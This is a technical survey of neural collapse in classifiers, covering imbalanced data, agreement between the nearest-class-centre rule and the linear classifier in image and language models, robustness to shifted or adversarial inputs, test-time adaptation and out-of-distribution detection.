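Xie and colleagues propose a loss that builds the balanced goal into training. It multiplies the term for class k in the denominator of cross-entropy by n_k/n_y, where y is the right class. This is the same as adding log n_k to the score of each class k during training and leaving it out at test time, so the network no longer has to learn the class frequencies. In a later comparison by Wang, Gao and Xie, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-LT reached 52.8% accuracy with this loss and 44.3% with plain cross-entropy.

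### Attempts to restore alignment

Since 2024, several groups have tried to bring back the geometry of balanced training, including the match between weights and class means.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification*, found that imbalance squeezes the class means of rare classes together, and does the same to their weight vectors. An earlier remedy, which fixes the weight vectors in a simplex and trains only the features, didn't restore self-duality. The distance between weights and class means stayed well above its value in balanced training because the means of the rare classes were still squeezed together.

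Their own method penalises any deviation from simplex angles, with separate penalties for the class means and the weight vectors. They argue that self-duality follows, but it doesn't in general, because both penalties are zero for two perfect simplexes even when one is rotated relative to the other. The rest of the training has to align them, and in their networks the distance between them did fall close to zero.

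Wang, Gao and Xie (2025), in *Space Alignment Matters*, work out what such a rotation costs. They use the exponent β of Papyan and colleagues, where a larger β means that errors vanish faster as the noise on new features shrinks. If each weight vector makes an angle α with its class mean, then

$$\beta\le\cos^2\alpha\cdot\frac{C}{4(C-1)}$$

The cosine appears because rotating the borders brings some of them closer to the class means. At 30 degrees, β is at least a quarter smaller than with perfect alignment. The rule and the classifier also disagree in this setting, although the means and the weights each have ideal geometry.

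An imbalanced training set can produce misaligned weights in the first place. *MARGIN* (2026), which is about detecting vulnerable software code, writes the direction of a weight vector as

$$a_i\mu_i-\sum_{j\ne i}b_{ij}\mu_j$$

where the μs are centred class means and b_ij measures how hard the examples of class j push w_i away. When every b_ij equals the same b, the sum simplifies, because the centred means add up to zero, and the direction is (a_i + b)μ_i. This is self-duality. When some classes push harder than others, the weight vector leans away from them, and rescaling its length can't correct the lean.

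Wang and colleagues tried three ways to align each weight vector with its class mean: a penalty on the angle between them, a direct rotation of the weights towards the means, and a filter that removes the part of each update that would increase the angle. All three improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT when added to plain cross-entropy. Accuracy fell when they reversed the penalty to push weights and means apart. Because they changed the alignment deliberately, this is better evidence that alignment affects accuracy than a correlation between the two.

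On ImageNet-LT, however, the angle penalty raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 only from 44.3% to 44.8%. For the same type of network, Kang and colleagues gained 5.1 points (41.6% to 46.7%) with τ-normalisation alone. The alignment methods act on directions and leave the weight lengths unequal, which is probably why they gain so little.

In *BCE3S*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) fixed the length of every weight vector at 1 and replaced cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy. They also added two losses, one that pulls the features of each class closer together and one that spreads the weight vectors evenly.

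Each row of the table shows how one geometric component of a method affects overall accuracy (per cent) on CIFAR100-LT with a size ratio of 100. The rest of the method stays the same.

| Work | Component | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Angle penalty, added to cross-entropy | 42.1 | 44.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simplex angles for means and weights | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Evenly spread weight vectors | 55.0 | 56.0 |
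| Hwang and colleagues | Larger margins for rare classes | 52.4 | 54.7 |

Each component is worth one to two points. The much larger differences between rows come from data augmentation, contrastive losses and rebalancing.

The last row comes from a paper that disputes the goal itself. Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026), in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, argue that the features of rare classes should not collapse fully. In their model, a test example of class c is classified correctly when a margin is positive. Letting the features of the class spread by an amount s lowers the average margin from γ to γ − as, but it also lowers the noise that comes from having few training examples. That noise has variance φ(s)/n_c, on top of a variance σ² that no amount of data removes. Some spread then beats full collapse whenever the class has fewer examples than

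$$n^*=\frac{-\gamma\varphi'(0)-2a\varphi(0)}{2a\sigma^2}$$

This result depends mainly on the assumption that φ falls as s rises. If spreading the features did not reduce the estimation noise, n* would be negative and full collapse would always be best.

Their experiments are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. They fixed the weights in a simplex and required larger margins for rarer classes during training. On CIFAR100-LT test images, the features of few-shot classes were then 1.76 times as spread out as those of many-shot classes, compared with 1.33 times under cross-entropy, and few-shot accuracy was higher. But a network that generalises badly to rare classes also scatters their test features, so the wider spread may not be what raised accuracy. Their best overall result, 54.7%, is also below the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues got by pursuing full collapse, but the training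 recipes differed, so comparing accuracies can't settle which geometry is better.

### Classes that arrive in sequence

In class-incremental learning, a network learns its classes in batches, for example 20 classes and then 20 more, and must then recognise all 40. Most methods store only a few examples of the old classes, so at each stage the new classes are frequent and the old ones rare. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) notes that, without countermeasures, a standard classifier ends up predicting only the most recent classes. Researchers call this skew in the predictions task-recency bias, and the bias terms b_c are only one possible cause of it. When a training step includes no examples of an old class, that class's weight vector behaves like those of the empty classes in open-set recognition.

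*iCaRL* (2016) replaced the trained classifier with class means. It stores a set of examples for each class and applies the nearest-class-centre rule to their average features. It can recompute these averages after each stage to match the changed features, whereas an old weight vector may still point to where its class used to be.

Later comparisons mostly favoured the class means. *Supervised Contrastive Replay* (2021) compared them with the trained classifier in online learning, where data arrive as a stream. Class means were significantly more accurate with all five training methods on all three datasets.

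*Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) disputes the reason for this advantage. The trained classifier did about as well as the class means once it was trained with a softmax temperature of 3, which divides the scores by 3 before they are turned into probabilities. Adjusting the decision thresholds also removed the classifier's bias towards the new classes. These results suggest that the class means did better because of this bias, not because classifying by distance is better in itself. Kang and colleagues' results support this, since rescaled weights matched or beat class means there too.

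*Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five batches of 20 classes to measure how much of the accuracy loss comes from the last layer. By the end, the network strongly favoured the newest 20 classes. The paper then froze the features and retrained only the last layer on all the training images, old and new, which improved accuracy over the 100 classes by 20%. Accuracy was still lower than that of a network trained on all the data from the start, and the remaining gap comes from the features. A real incremental learner couldn't retrain this way because it no longer has the old images.

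Several corrections make the weight vectors of old and new classes comparable in length, which also works for long-tailed data. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) still lists the nearest-class-mean classifier among the standard tricks, along with computing the loss only over the classes in the current batch and using separate softmax layers for old and new classes.

### When class means reveal unused information

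If class means beat the trained classifier on rare classes, we can reasonably conclude that the features held information the classifier misused. Both methods use the same features, and the class means are computed only from training data, so the feature space allowed better borders for those classes than the ones training found.

But a gain on rare classes alone doesn't show that class means are the better classifier, because any classifier can raise its accuracy on rare classes by predicting them more often, which lowers its accuracy on the others. On iNaturalist, class means gained 1.6 points on few-shot classes but lost 14.7 on many-shot ones, and overall accuracy fell. On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, overall accuracy on a balanced test set rose along with few-shot accuracy, so class means did better there if every class counts equally.

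When class means do worse than the trained classifier, the features may still hold information that the classifier doesn't use. On iNaturalist, class means scored 2.7 points below the joint classifier, but with τ-normalised weights the same features gave 69.3% accuracy, 3.5 points above the joint classifier.

A handful of examples gives a poor estimate of a class mean. Let S be the average squared distance between a feature and the true mean of its class. The average of n examples then misses the true mean by an average squared distance of S/n, which adds S/n to the expected squared distance between the estimated mean and any new feature. Rare classes therefore appear farther away than they are. Suppose S equals the squared distance between a frequent class's mean and a rare one's. If the rare class has 5 examples, the border between them lies, on average, 60% of the way from the frequent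 mean to the rare one, instead of halfway. With 500 examples, it lies at 50.1%. This error may explain why class means do worse than the trained classifier on rare classes in some experiments, and where they do better, they do so despite it.

The features of a rare class's training images may not resemble those of its new images, because the network has fitted the few training images closely. In Fan and colleagues' final network, the training features were compact, with little difference between frequent and rare classes, but test accuracy was 83.3% on many-shot classes and 22.8% on few-shot ones. The features of new images from rare classes evidently landed far from the training features. In that case the class mean is a precise average of features unlike those of new images. Testing class means or a classifier retrained on the same images then can't show how well the network's features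 would work with better examples.

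## Agreement in language models

Language models are also classifiers. They predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and every token in the vocabulary is a class. The network turns the text so far, called the context, into a feature, and its linear classifier scores every token. The token that comes next in the training text is the right class, so every position in the text is a training example.

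A token's class mean is the average feature of all the contexts it followed. The nearest-class-centre rule therefore predicts the token whose usual contexts most resemble the current one.

### Why the usual conditions fail

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which neural collapse usually appears. Language modelling breaks all of them.

- The classes should outnumber the feature entries by at most one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than their features have entries.
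- The classes should be equal in size. A few tokens, such as the full stop, are extremely common, and most are rare.
- Very similar inputs should belong to the same class. In text, the same context can have several continuations.
- Training should continue past zero error. Most language models see their training data only a few times.

Ambiguous contexts damage the nearest-class-centre rule most. Wu and Papyan trained on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories. More than half of its sequences begin "Once upon a time", and three quarters of those continue with a comma. The network computes the same feature for each of these identical openings, even when the next token differs, so it can't classify every training example correctly.

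Suppose, for simplicity, that a comma follows "Once upon a time" three quarters of the time, "there" follows it otherwise, and "there" never follows any other context. The class mean of "there" is then the feature of "Once upon a time". The comma also follows many other contexts, so its mean lies elsewhere. The nearest-class-centre rule therefore always predicts "there" and is right a quarter of the time, while a well-trained linear classifier predicts the comma and is right three quarters of the time. More training wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the rule takes no account of how often each token follows.

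Ambiguity also hinders variability collapse. If every token had a single feature, a model with 29,233 tokens could produce only 29,233 different probability distributions over the next token. But a comma may be certain in one context, three times as likely as "there" in another, and as likely as "there" in a third. A good model needs a different feature for each of these contexts.

### More classes than feature dimensions

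A simplex of C classes needs C − 1 dimensions, and researchers have worked out what could replace it when the features have fewer. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) describes a network with two-dimensional features trained on ten handwritten digits, and hypothesises that class means and weight vectors spread evenly over a sphere. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, proved a related result for the unconstrained features model with vectors of fixed length. Under certain technical conditions, training maximises the smallest one-vs-rest margin, which is the distance from a class's weight vector to the nearest mixture of the others. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) covers cases where the number of classes is between d + 2 and 2d, where d is the feature dimension. With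 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit is 2,048 classes, well below the size of a language model's vocabulary.

The nearest-class-centre rule can agree with a linear classifier even when the class means don't form a simplex. For example, suppose ten class means are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, and the classifier uses them as its weight vectors with no biases. Because the means are equally long, the two methods agree on every input.

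With more classes than dimensions, agreement may not require self-duality. For example, four classes could have means (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and weight vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), without biases. The linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule then always agree, because both depend only on the signs of the two feature entries. The cosine between each weight vector and its class mean is 0.77, whereas self-duality would make it 1. The weights have more freedom here than in a simplex because the regions of diagonally opposite classes share no border and meet only at the origin.

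The same construction with 15 feature entries gives 32,768 classes. The cosines can then fall to 0.26 while the two methods still agree on every input. Real token means surely don't sit at the corners of a cube, but the example shows that low alignment doesn't prove the methods disagree.

### The measured agreement rates

Wu and Papyan trained small transformers on about 2.1 million stories containing 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories with a child's vocabulary of around 1,500 words, but names, word fragments and rarer words bring the number of token classes to 29,233. A class has 16,000 training examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.

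Wu and Papyan used 30 network designs, with feature vectors of 64 to 1,024 entries and 1 to 12 layers. The models had between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters and no biases in the linear classifier, as is common in language models. They trained the models for one, three or ten passes through the data, with weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1, and measured the agreement rate over all positions in the validation text.

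The rates appear only in plots and range from roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The axes have a per cent sign, but the formula gives a proportion, so the rates are most likely 10% to 30%.

| Change | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| More feature entries | Rises, though at some depths it levels off or falls until the model trains for longer |
| More layers | Rises |
| More passes | Rises. With weight decay of 0.0005, no model reached 30% after one pass, and the best reached about 30% after three |
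| Stronger weight decay | Rises. With weight decay of 0.1, the best models reached about 30% after a single pass |

Even the best of these rates are low compared with the CIFAR-100 network of Ben-Shaul and Dekel, where the two methods agreed on about 95% of test images. Wu and Papyan point out that their rates are far above chance, but chance is a weak baseline, since two random guesses among 29,233 tokens match about 0.003% of the time. A stricter baseline would account for both methods often picking common tokens. The measure counts positions in the text, so common tokens dominate it and it shows little about how well the rule works on rare ones.

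### Rising agreement without alignment

Agreement rose with width and depth, but the alignment between weight vectors and class means showed no meaningful trend with either. The average cosine between a weight vector and its centred class mean was about 0.15 to 0.25 after one pass and 0.3 to 0.4 after ten.

Some of this misalignment may be harmless, as in the AdamW image networks. Wu and Papyan compared the centred means with the raw weight vectors, which may share a component that lowers the cosines without affecting any prediction.

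Agreement between the nearest-class-centre rule and the linear classifier also depends on the network's width. Suppose that 29,233 class means of length 1 point in random directions, and that each weight vector, also of length 1, has a cosine of 0.3 with its own class mean and is otherwise random. If a feature equals one of the class means, the nearest-class-centre rule picks that class, and the linear classifier gives it a score of 0.3. The other classes' scores scatter around zero, and the highest is typically about 0.48 with 64 feature entries and 0.13 with 1,024. The classifier and the rule therefore almost always disagree with 64 entries and almost always agree with 1,024, although the cosine is 0.3 in both cases.

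Real class means aren't random, since related words follow similar contexts, and this explanation covers only width. Depth might help by moving features closer to their class means. Wu and Papyan found that scatter within classes fell as models grew, but their measure divides the scatter by the fourth power of the distance between class means. Doubling the length of every feature would cut this measure to a quarter without changing any angles or relative distances, and their class means got longer with width and training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the work found a 145-fold improvement with scale using a measure with the same exponent, and attributes a factor of 64 to the wider features alone. The agreement rate doesn't have this problem because, without biases, rescaling all the features changes neither method's pick.

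A classifier without biases also can't compensate for class means of unequal length. Abrahao found that in all 14 models tested, the means of frequent tokens tended to lie closer to the global mean. Wu and Papyan examined 15 words with several meanings, such as "bank", "spring" and "well". In their most fully trained model, 13 of the 15 had class means closer to the global mean than the average token's. This may be because, as in the Burma example, the mean falls between a word's separate clusters. But some of these words are common, so frequency may explain part of the effect.

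### Agreement and validation loss

Across the models, higher agreement went with lower validation loss. Larger and longer-trained models do better on almost any measure, so this correlation alone is weak evidence of a direct link. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of a two-layer model with 768-dimensional features, changing only the order of the training data. They computed each collapse measure's correlation with validation loss and ran a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing of models and losses 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

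| Measure | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.490 | 0.0001 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | 0.488 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality | 0.322 | 0.0063 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.219 | 0.0317 |
| Variability collapse | 0.192 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.026 | 0.4870 |
| Evenness of alignment across classes | 0.00004 | 0.9784 |

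Agreement has the strongest link, with differences in the losses statistically accounting for about half of its variation (R² = 0.49). With seven tests, a cautious p-value threshold for each would be about 0.007, and only the three strongest links pass it. The size of the link with agreement is much less certain than its existence, since with 21 models the usual 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.15 to 0.76.

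This is decent evidence that, in this one small model, the runs with better predictions also followed the nearest-class-centre rule more closely, but not that following the rule improved their predictions. A lucky data order could improve both prediction and agreement with the rule. The two are also measured on the same validation text, and a model that learns to recognise obvious continuations improves on both, because its linear classifier and its class means will pick the same obvious token. As in the dispute over image classifiers, a causal claim would need an experiment that changes agreement directly.

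Wu and Papyan acknowledge that the 21 models trained for only one pass with weak weight decay, and that the result may not carry over to larger models. The results for self-duality are a reason for caution, because self-duality was linked to loss among the 21 copies but hardly at all across models of different sizes. The evenness of alignment showed the opposite pattern.

### Larger and fine-tuned models

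Nobody appears to have published an agreement rate for a larger language model or for a transformer fine-tuned to classify text. The studies from 2025 and 2026 measure other geometric properties.

Abrahao analysed GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at the layer before the last. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the total variance in 13 of the 14 models, and 69% in GPT-2 XL. This share did not consistently rise or fall with model size, so there is no sign that larger models approach variability collapse.

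Abrahao argues that this scatter stores information about the context, and proves a lower limit for a choice between two tokens a and b:

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

D is the average squared distance of the features from their mean, over contexts in which a or b comes next. q̄ is the average probability the model gives to a rather than b, I is the information the context gives about which of the two comes next, and R is an upper limit on the length of w_a − w_b. Without biases, the model's preference for a over b depends only on (w_a − w_b)·h, so it can change with context only if the features vary along that direction. The variance along that direction has its own lower limit. In 286 token pairs from four models, the variance always exceeded this limit, and the median ratio of variance to limit was 21.

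The limit is compatible with neural collapse, despite the paper's title. If the context always determined which of two tokens came next, the features could lie at two points, one for each token, and satisfy the limit with no scatter within either class. Collapse fails because contexts differ in how strongly they determine the next token.

Longer training may not help either. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that, in artificial languages, groupings by meaning appear early and then give way to the symmetric geometry of neural collapse. Abrahao found that, in Pythia models, the share of variance between groups of tokens peaked early and fell, then partly recovered in four of six model sizes.

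Other work deals more directly with the linear classifier. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* reports that token features align more closely with word embeddings in language models trained to reduce social bias. In the student project *Neural Collapse in Quantized Neural Networks*, Regely tried to produce collapse in small transformers by giving every predicted token the same number of examples. Regely defines the agreement rate but reports no value for it. Regely also notes that many language models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which limits how freely the weight vectors can line up with the class means.

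Fine-tuning for a task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative restores most of the missing conditions. The two classes can be equal in size, most texts have one clear label, and training can continue to zero error. The theory therefore predicts agreement far higher than 30%, perhaps close to that of image classifiers. Testing this would take little compute, since Wu and Papyan needed at most six hours on one graphics processor for each pass over 470 million tokens of training text.

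## Shifted inputs, attacks and unknown classes

The agreement rates so far come from inputs of the same kind as the training data. A network in use also receives blurred photographs, images altered to fool it, and objects from classes absent from its training data. If its weights, biases and class means meet the conditions for agreement, the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule still pick the same class on all of these inputs, because the conditions guarantee agreement everywhere in feature space, but that class can be wrong.

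In the two-class network with means (3, 0) and (−1, 0) and the right biases, the network and the nearest-class-centre rule both place the border where the first coordinate equals 1. If fog adds 3 to the first coordinate of every feature, class 1's features move to (6, 0) and class 2's to (2, 0), so both methods put every image in class 1. They agree on 100% of images, but their accuracy is 50% if the classes are equally common.

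### Images altered to fool the network

An adversarial attack makes a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Su and colleagues trained VGG11 and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data, long enough for the training features to collapse. Their attack takes ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and changes each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. It cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise of a similar size barely affected the collapse measures.

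The attacked features formed neither tight clusters nor a simplex when grouped by their true classes. When they were grouped by the class that the network now predicted, the average direction of each group on CIFAR-10 was within about 11 degrees of the predicted class's original mean, whereas different classes are 96 degrees apart. The lengths of these averages varied a lot. When Su and colleagues steered every class towards the next one in the list, all the attacks succeeded. The attacked features again pointed towards the corners of the original simplex but had uneven lengths, a pattern the paper calls cluster leaping.

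An attacked feature therefore lands near the wrong class mean, at least in angle, so the nearest-class-centre rule should mostly repeat the linear classifier's mistake. The two may still disagree because of the uneven lengths, since a feature's length can change which mean is nearest. Su and colleagues don't establish how often this happens. They report that on attacked training images the rule's accuracy and its "matching rate" with the network coincide. If an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the two rates can't both be high, because the rule is wrong whenever it matches the network. They probably compared the rule's pick on the attacked image with the network's pick on the original.

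Earlier layers behave differently. In the undefended networks, the rule applied to early layers classified about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, for both training and test images, and attacked features at those layers were as collapsed as ordinary ones. But early layers may simply do about as badly on attacked images as on any others. In Ben-Shaul and Dekel's ResNet18, the rule after the first group of layers matched the network on only 47% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The attack also targeted the network's output, so an attack aimed at the early-layer rule might well defeat it.

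Adversarial training, a common defence, replaces each training image with an attacked version and recomputes the attack as the network changes. Su and colleagues trained networks this way until they classified all the original and attacked training images correctly. Each set of features formed a simplex, and the two simplexes coincided, although the features of attacked images were more scattered. The rule therefore also works on attacked training images, though training images are a weak test of it. On test images, features were even less collapsed after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

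Another defence, TRADES, trains on the original images and penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack. Both parts of its loss went to zero, but the collapse measures stayed about ten times as high as with adversarial training, and the features did not approach a simplex. Collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness. It isn't sufficient either, since the undefended networks had collapsed on their training images and still misclassified every attacked image.

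### Corrupted images and new domains

Noise, blur and fog move features in a fairly orderly way. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) splits the change a corruption makes to a feature into three parts: a shift shared by all images, a further shift for each class, and a remainder for each image. In a vision transformer tested on 50,000 ImageNet images with heavy noise, the average cosine between the features of a clean image and its noisy copy was −0.44. Subtracting the shared shift raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the class shifts as well raised it only to 0.64.

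This is the fog example on a larger scale. A shared shift breaks both the linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule, because the weights and the class means both reflect where the classes were before the shift. The same remedy works for both. Murphy and colleagues subtract the average feature of the test images seen so far, then apply the linear classifier unchanged. In the example, the average of 6 and 2 is 4, and subtracting it moves the classes to 2 and −2, on either side of the border.

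The method assumes that the training features average to zero. The theory for cross-entropy and balanced classes predicts this when features can be negative. For squared loss, the learned biases already correct for the old global mean, so Murphy and colleagues replace them all with 1/C. They tested the method only on vision transformers. In a ResNet trained with cross-entropy, the global mean isn't zero, so subtracting the whole average could overcorrect.

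Other methods replace the linear classifier with class centres that follow the test data. The best known is T3A, which Iwasawa and Matsuo published in 2021. As *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) describes it, T3A keeps a set of vectors for each class, starting with that class's weight vector rescaled to length 1. It adds each test input's features to the set for the class that the network predicts, and assigns the input to the class whose set has the nearest average. If self-duality holds, the starting vectors point along the centred class means, so T3A begins close to a rule that picks the class centre nearest in direction. The added features then move the centres towards where the classes seem to lie in the test data.

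The evidence for T3A is mixed. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) compared four such methods on tasks where the test images come from a different domain than the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. Only T3A improved accuracy on every dataset. The paper's own method, which trains a separate classifier for each training domain, beat T3A by 0.7 percentage points when both started from ordinary training.

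Murphy and colleagues found no benefit. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their vision transformer on corrupted images (ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches (ImageNet-S) when it was adapted on 512 images at a time.

| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.6 | 80.4 | 59.2 | 45.4 |
| T3A | 55.2 | 80.1 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
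| Subtracting the average feature | 59.2 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 47.2 |

Only the gain of 3.6 points on ImageNet-C is clearly larger than the margins of error, and most of it comes from a few corruptions. On images with reduced contrast, subtracting the average raised accuracy from 32.6% to 58.2%, while T3A lowered it to 27.5%.

T3A is at a disadvantage here because 512 images spread over 1,000 classes give it only about half an image per class. Also, when the network is right on only a third of the images, most of the features T3A collects go into the wrong sets. A shared shift is much easier to estimate, since every image contributes to it and no labels are needed. Murphy and colleagues estimated it from images of a single class, which raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by over 3 points. The domain-generalisation tasks mostly have far fewer classes, which probably suits T3A better.

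Newer methods use the centres to move the features rather than the borders between classes. *BP-TTA* (2026) argues that adjusting only the classifier isn't enough when the test data keep changing, and uses class prototypes to guide the features. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the classifier's weight vectors in place of the class means, because the training data are often unavailable at test time. It argues that the class means must change when the data distribution changes. This is usually true, but a shift that only makes some classes more common leaves the class means unchanged.

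Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, also pull features towards weight vectors. They measure the distance between a feature and a weight vector after rescaling both to length 1. The features of misclassified images in ImageNet-C were much farther from the true class's weight vector than from the predicted one's, and the gap grew with the severity of the corruption. They conclude that this misalignment causes the errors. But if the weight vectors have similar lengths and the biases are negligible, the network predicts the class whose weight vector is closest in angle to the feature, so the finding mostly restates that the images were misclassified.

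Their method still raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.9% to 66.5%, and a ResNet50's on CIFAR-10-C from 57.4% to 78.2%. Their transformer starts far below Murphy and colleagues', so the two papers' final accuracies aren't comparable. The method combines the pull towards weight vectors with a loss that rewards confident predictions, a filter that skips uncertain images, and a weighting of the rest. On ImageNet-C, the pull alone reached 53.2%, as did the other three parts together.

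### Misleading cues

A network may also learn to recognise grass instead of cows if most of its training photographs of cows show grass. Wang, Sun and colleagues studied this problem in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), using a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of images had a type of corruption that matched their class. They trained a ResNet-20 for 500 epochs. During the first 60, the network learned to use the corruptions, and the measures of variability collapse, simplex geometry and self-duality fell quickly. It then fitted the other 5% of images, but the measures stopped improving and never reached the values of a network trained on unbiased data.

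The network's accuracy was 39.5% on test images where corruption and class were unrelated. When only 0.5% of the training images went against the link between corruption and class, accuracy was 17.1%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a fixed vector to each training feature. The vector is a corner of a simplex and gives the classifier the image's corruption type, so the network has less need to detect the corruption. At test time they replace the vector with zeros. Accuracy rose to 65.3% in the 5% case and 40.1% in the 0.5% case. The method requires someone to label the misleading cue in every training image.

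They did not measure the nearest-class-centre rule, but misleading cues can make it fail in a way that corruption doesn't. Suppose the first entry of a feature records the cue and the second records the object. For class 1, 95% of the training features are at (4, 1) and 5% at (−4, 1). For class 2, 95% are at (−4, −1) and 5% at (4, −1). A linear classifier that uses only the second entry classifies every feature correctly. The class means are (3.6, 1) and (−3.6, −1), so the rule depends almost entirely on the cue. It puts the class 1 feature (−4, 1) in class 2, because that feature is 7.6 from the class 1 mean and only 2.0 from the class 2 mean. The rule gets 95% of the training features right, but only half of the test features if the cue is unrelated to the class in the test data.

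In this example, the two methods disagree on the 5% of training images that go against the pattern. Because disagreement on training data is normally close to zero in a network that fits its labels, it could reveal a misleading cue. This would work only if the network's features kept the object separate from the cue, and the low accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ordinary networks suggests that their features largely didn't.

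Adapting a network to test data can make this problem worse. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Chen and colleagues found that an unadapted ResNet50 had an average accuracy of 92.1% on this dataset, but only 70.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. Six of the eight adaptation methods they compared, including the popular Tent, lowered accuracy on that group, in one case to 41.1%. Their own method raised it to 76.6%, but the best rival was about as good, at 75.7% ± 2.2 points.

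### Why both rules must name a known class

A network trained on cats, dogs and birds will classify a truck as a cat, a dog or a bird, because some class always has the highest score and some class mean is always nearest, however far away it is. Adding spare classes to the classifier doesn't help by itself, because as training approaches its limit the network stops predicting classes that have no training examples.

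The linear classifier and the nearest-class-centre rule can both ignore strong evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the classifier uses them as weight vectors, and no training feature has a second entry near 5. If an unfamiliar input has the feature (0.1, 5), the second entry doesn't affect the classifier's scores, which are 0.1 and −0.1, and it adds 25 to both squared distances. Both rules therefore pick class 1, just as they would for (0.1, 0).

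Detectors for out-of-distribution inputs compute a score separate from the class prediction and reject the input if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers judge these detectors by two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

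### NECO: how much of a feature lies among the class means

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, build a detector on the part of the feature that the rules ignore. They observed that, as training goes on, the average feature of unfamiliar inputs becomes nearly perpendicular to each class mean, and they propose this as a fifth property of neural collapse. Their score is

$$\text{NECO}(h)=\frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|}$$

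where P keeps only the main directions in which the training features vary. Under neural collapse, these are the directions that the class means span. In the truck example the score is 0.02, while a typical cat feature such as (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.99.

The fifth property is too weak for the detector because it concerns only the average unfamiliar feature, and individual features can be quite different. If half the unfamiliar features were (5, 0, 1) and the other half (−5, 0, 1), their average would be (0, 0, 1), perpendicular to any class means in the plane of the first two entries. But each feature would score 0.98, so the detector would treat it as familiar. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add the hypothesis that the unfamiliar features form their own cluster.

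For vision transformers, the score is also multiplied by the highest class score. The table gives AUROC and FPR95, in per cent, averaged over the unfamiliar datasets. The standard baseline is the largest probability that the network assigns to any class. ViM combines the class scores with the length of the part of the feature outside the main directions. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance to the nearest class mean.

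| Familiar data and network | Largest probability | ViM | Mahalanobis | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 88.3 / 45.0 | 93.6 / 29.5 | 93.1 / 31.0 | 94.1 / 27.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinV2 | 78.8 / 66.7 | 77.3 / 69.8 | 81.0 / 71.8 | 80.6 / 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.6 / 57.1 | 90.0 / 45.6 | 85.8 / 63.4 | 91.3 / 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.3 / 84.4 | 76.9 / 78.7 | 67.9 / 88.5 | 79.4 / 70.0 |

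NECO has the best average FPR95 in every row, but its results vary across datasets. With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it did well on house numbers (88.6% AUROC) and poorly on CIFAR-10 photographs (70.3%), where using the largest probability as the score reached 75.4%. Photographs of similar objects probably produce features that lie among the known class means, and NECO can't tell such features from familiar ones. Ben Ammar and colleagues also report weaker results with DeiT, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network.

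### MahaVar: the spread of distances to all the class means

The nearest-class-centre rule uses only the order of the distances, but their sizes are informative too. The Mahalanobis detector uses the smallest one, measured as

$$d_c=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. Distances count for less in directions where features vary a lot. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales each feature to length 1.

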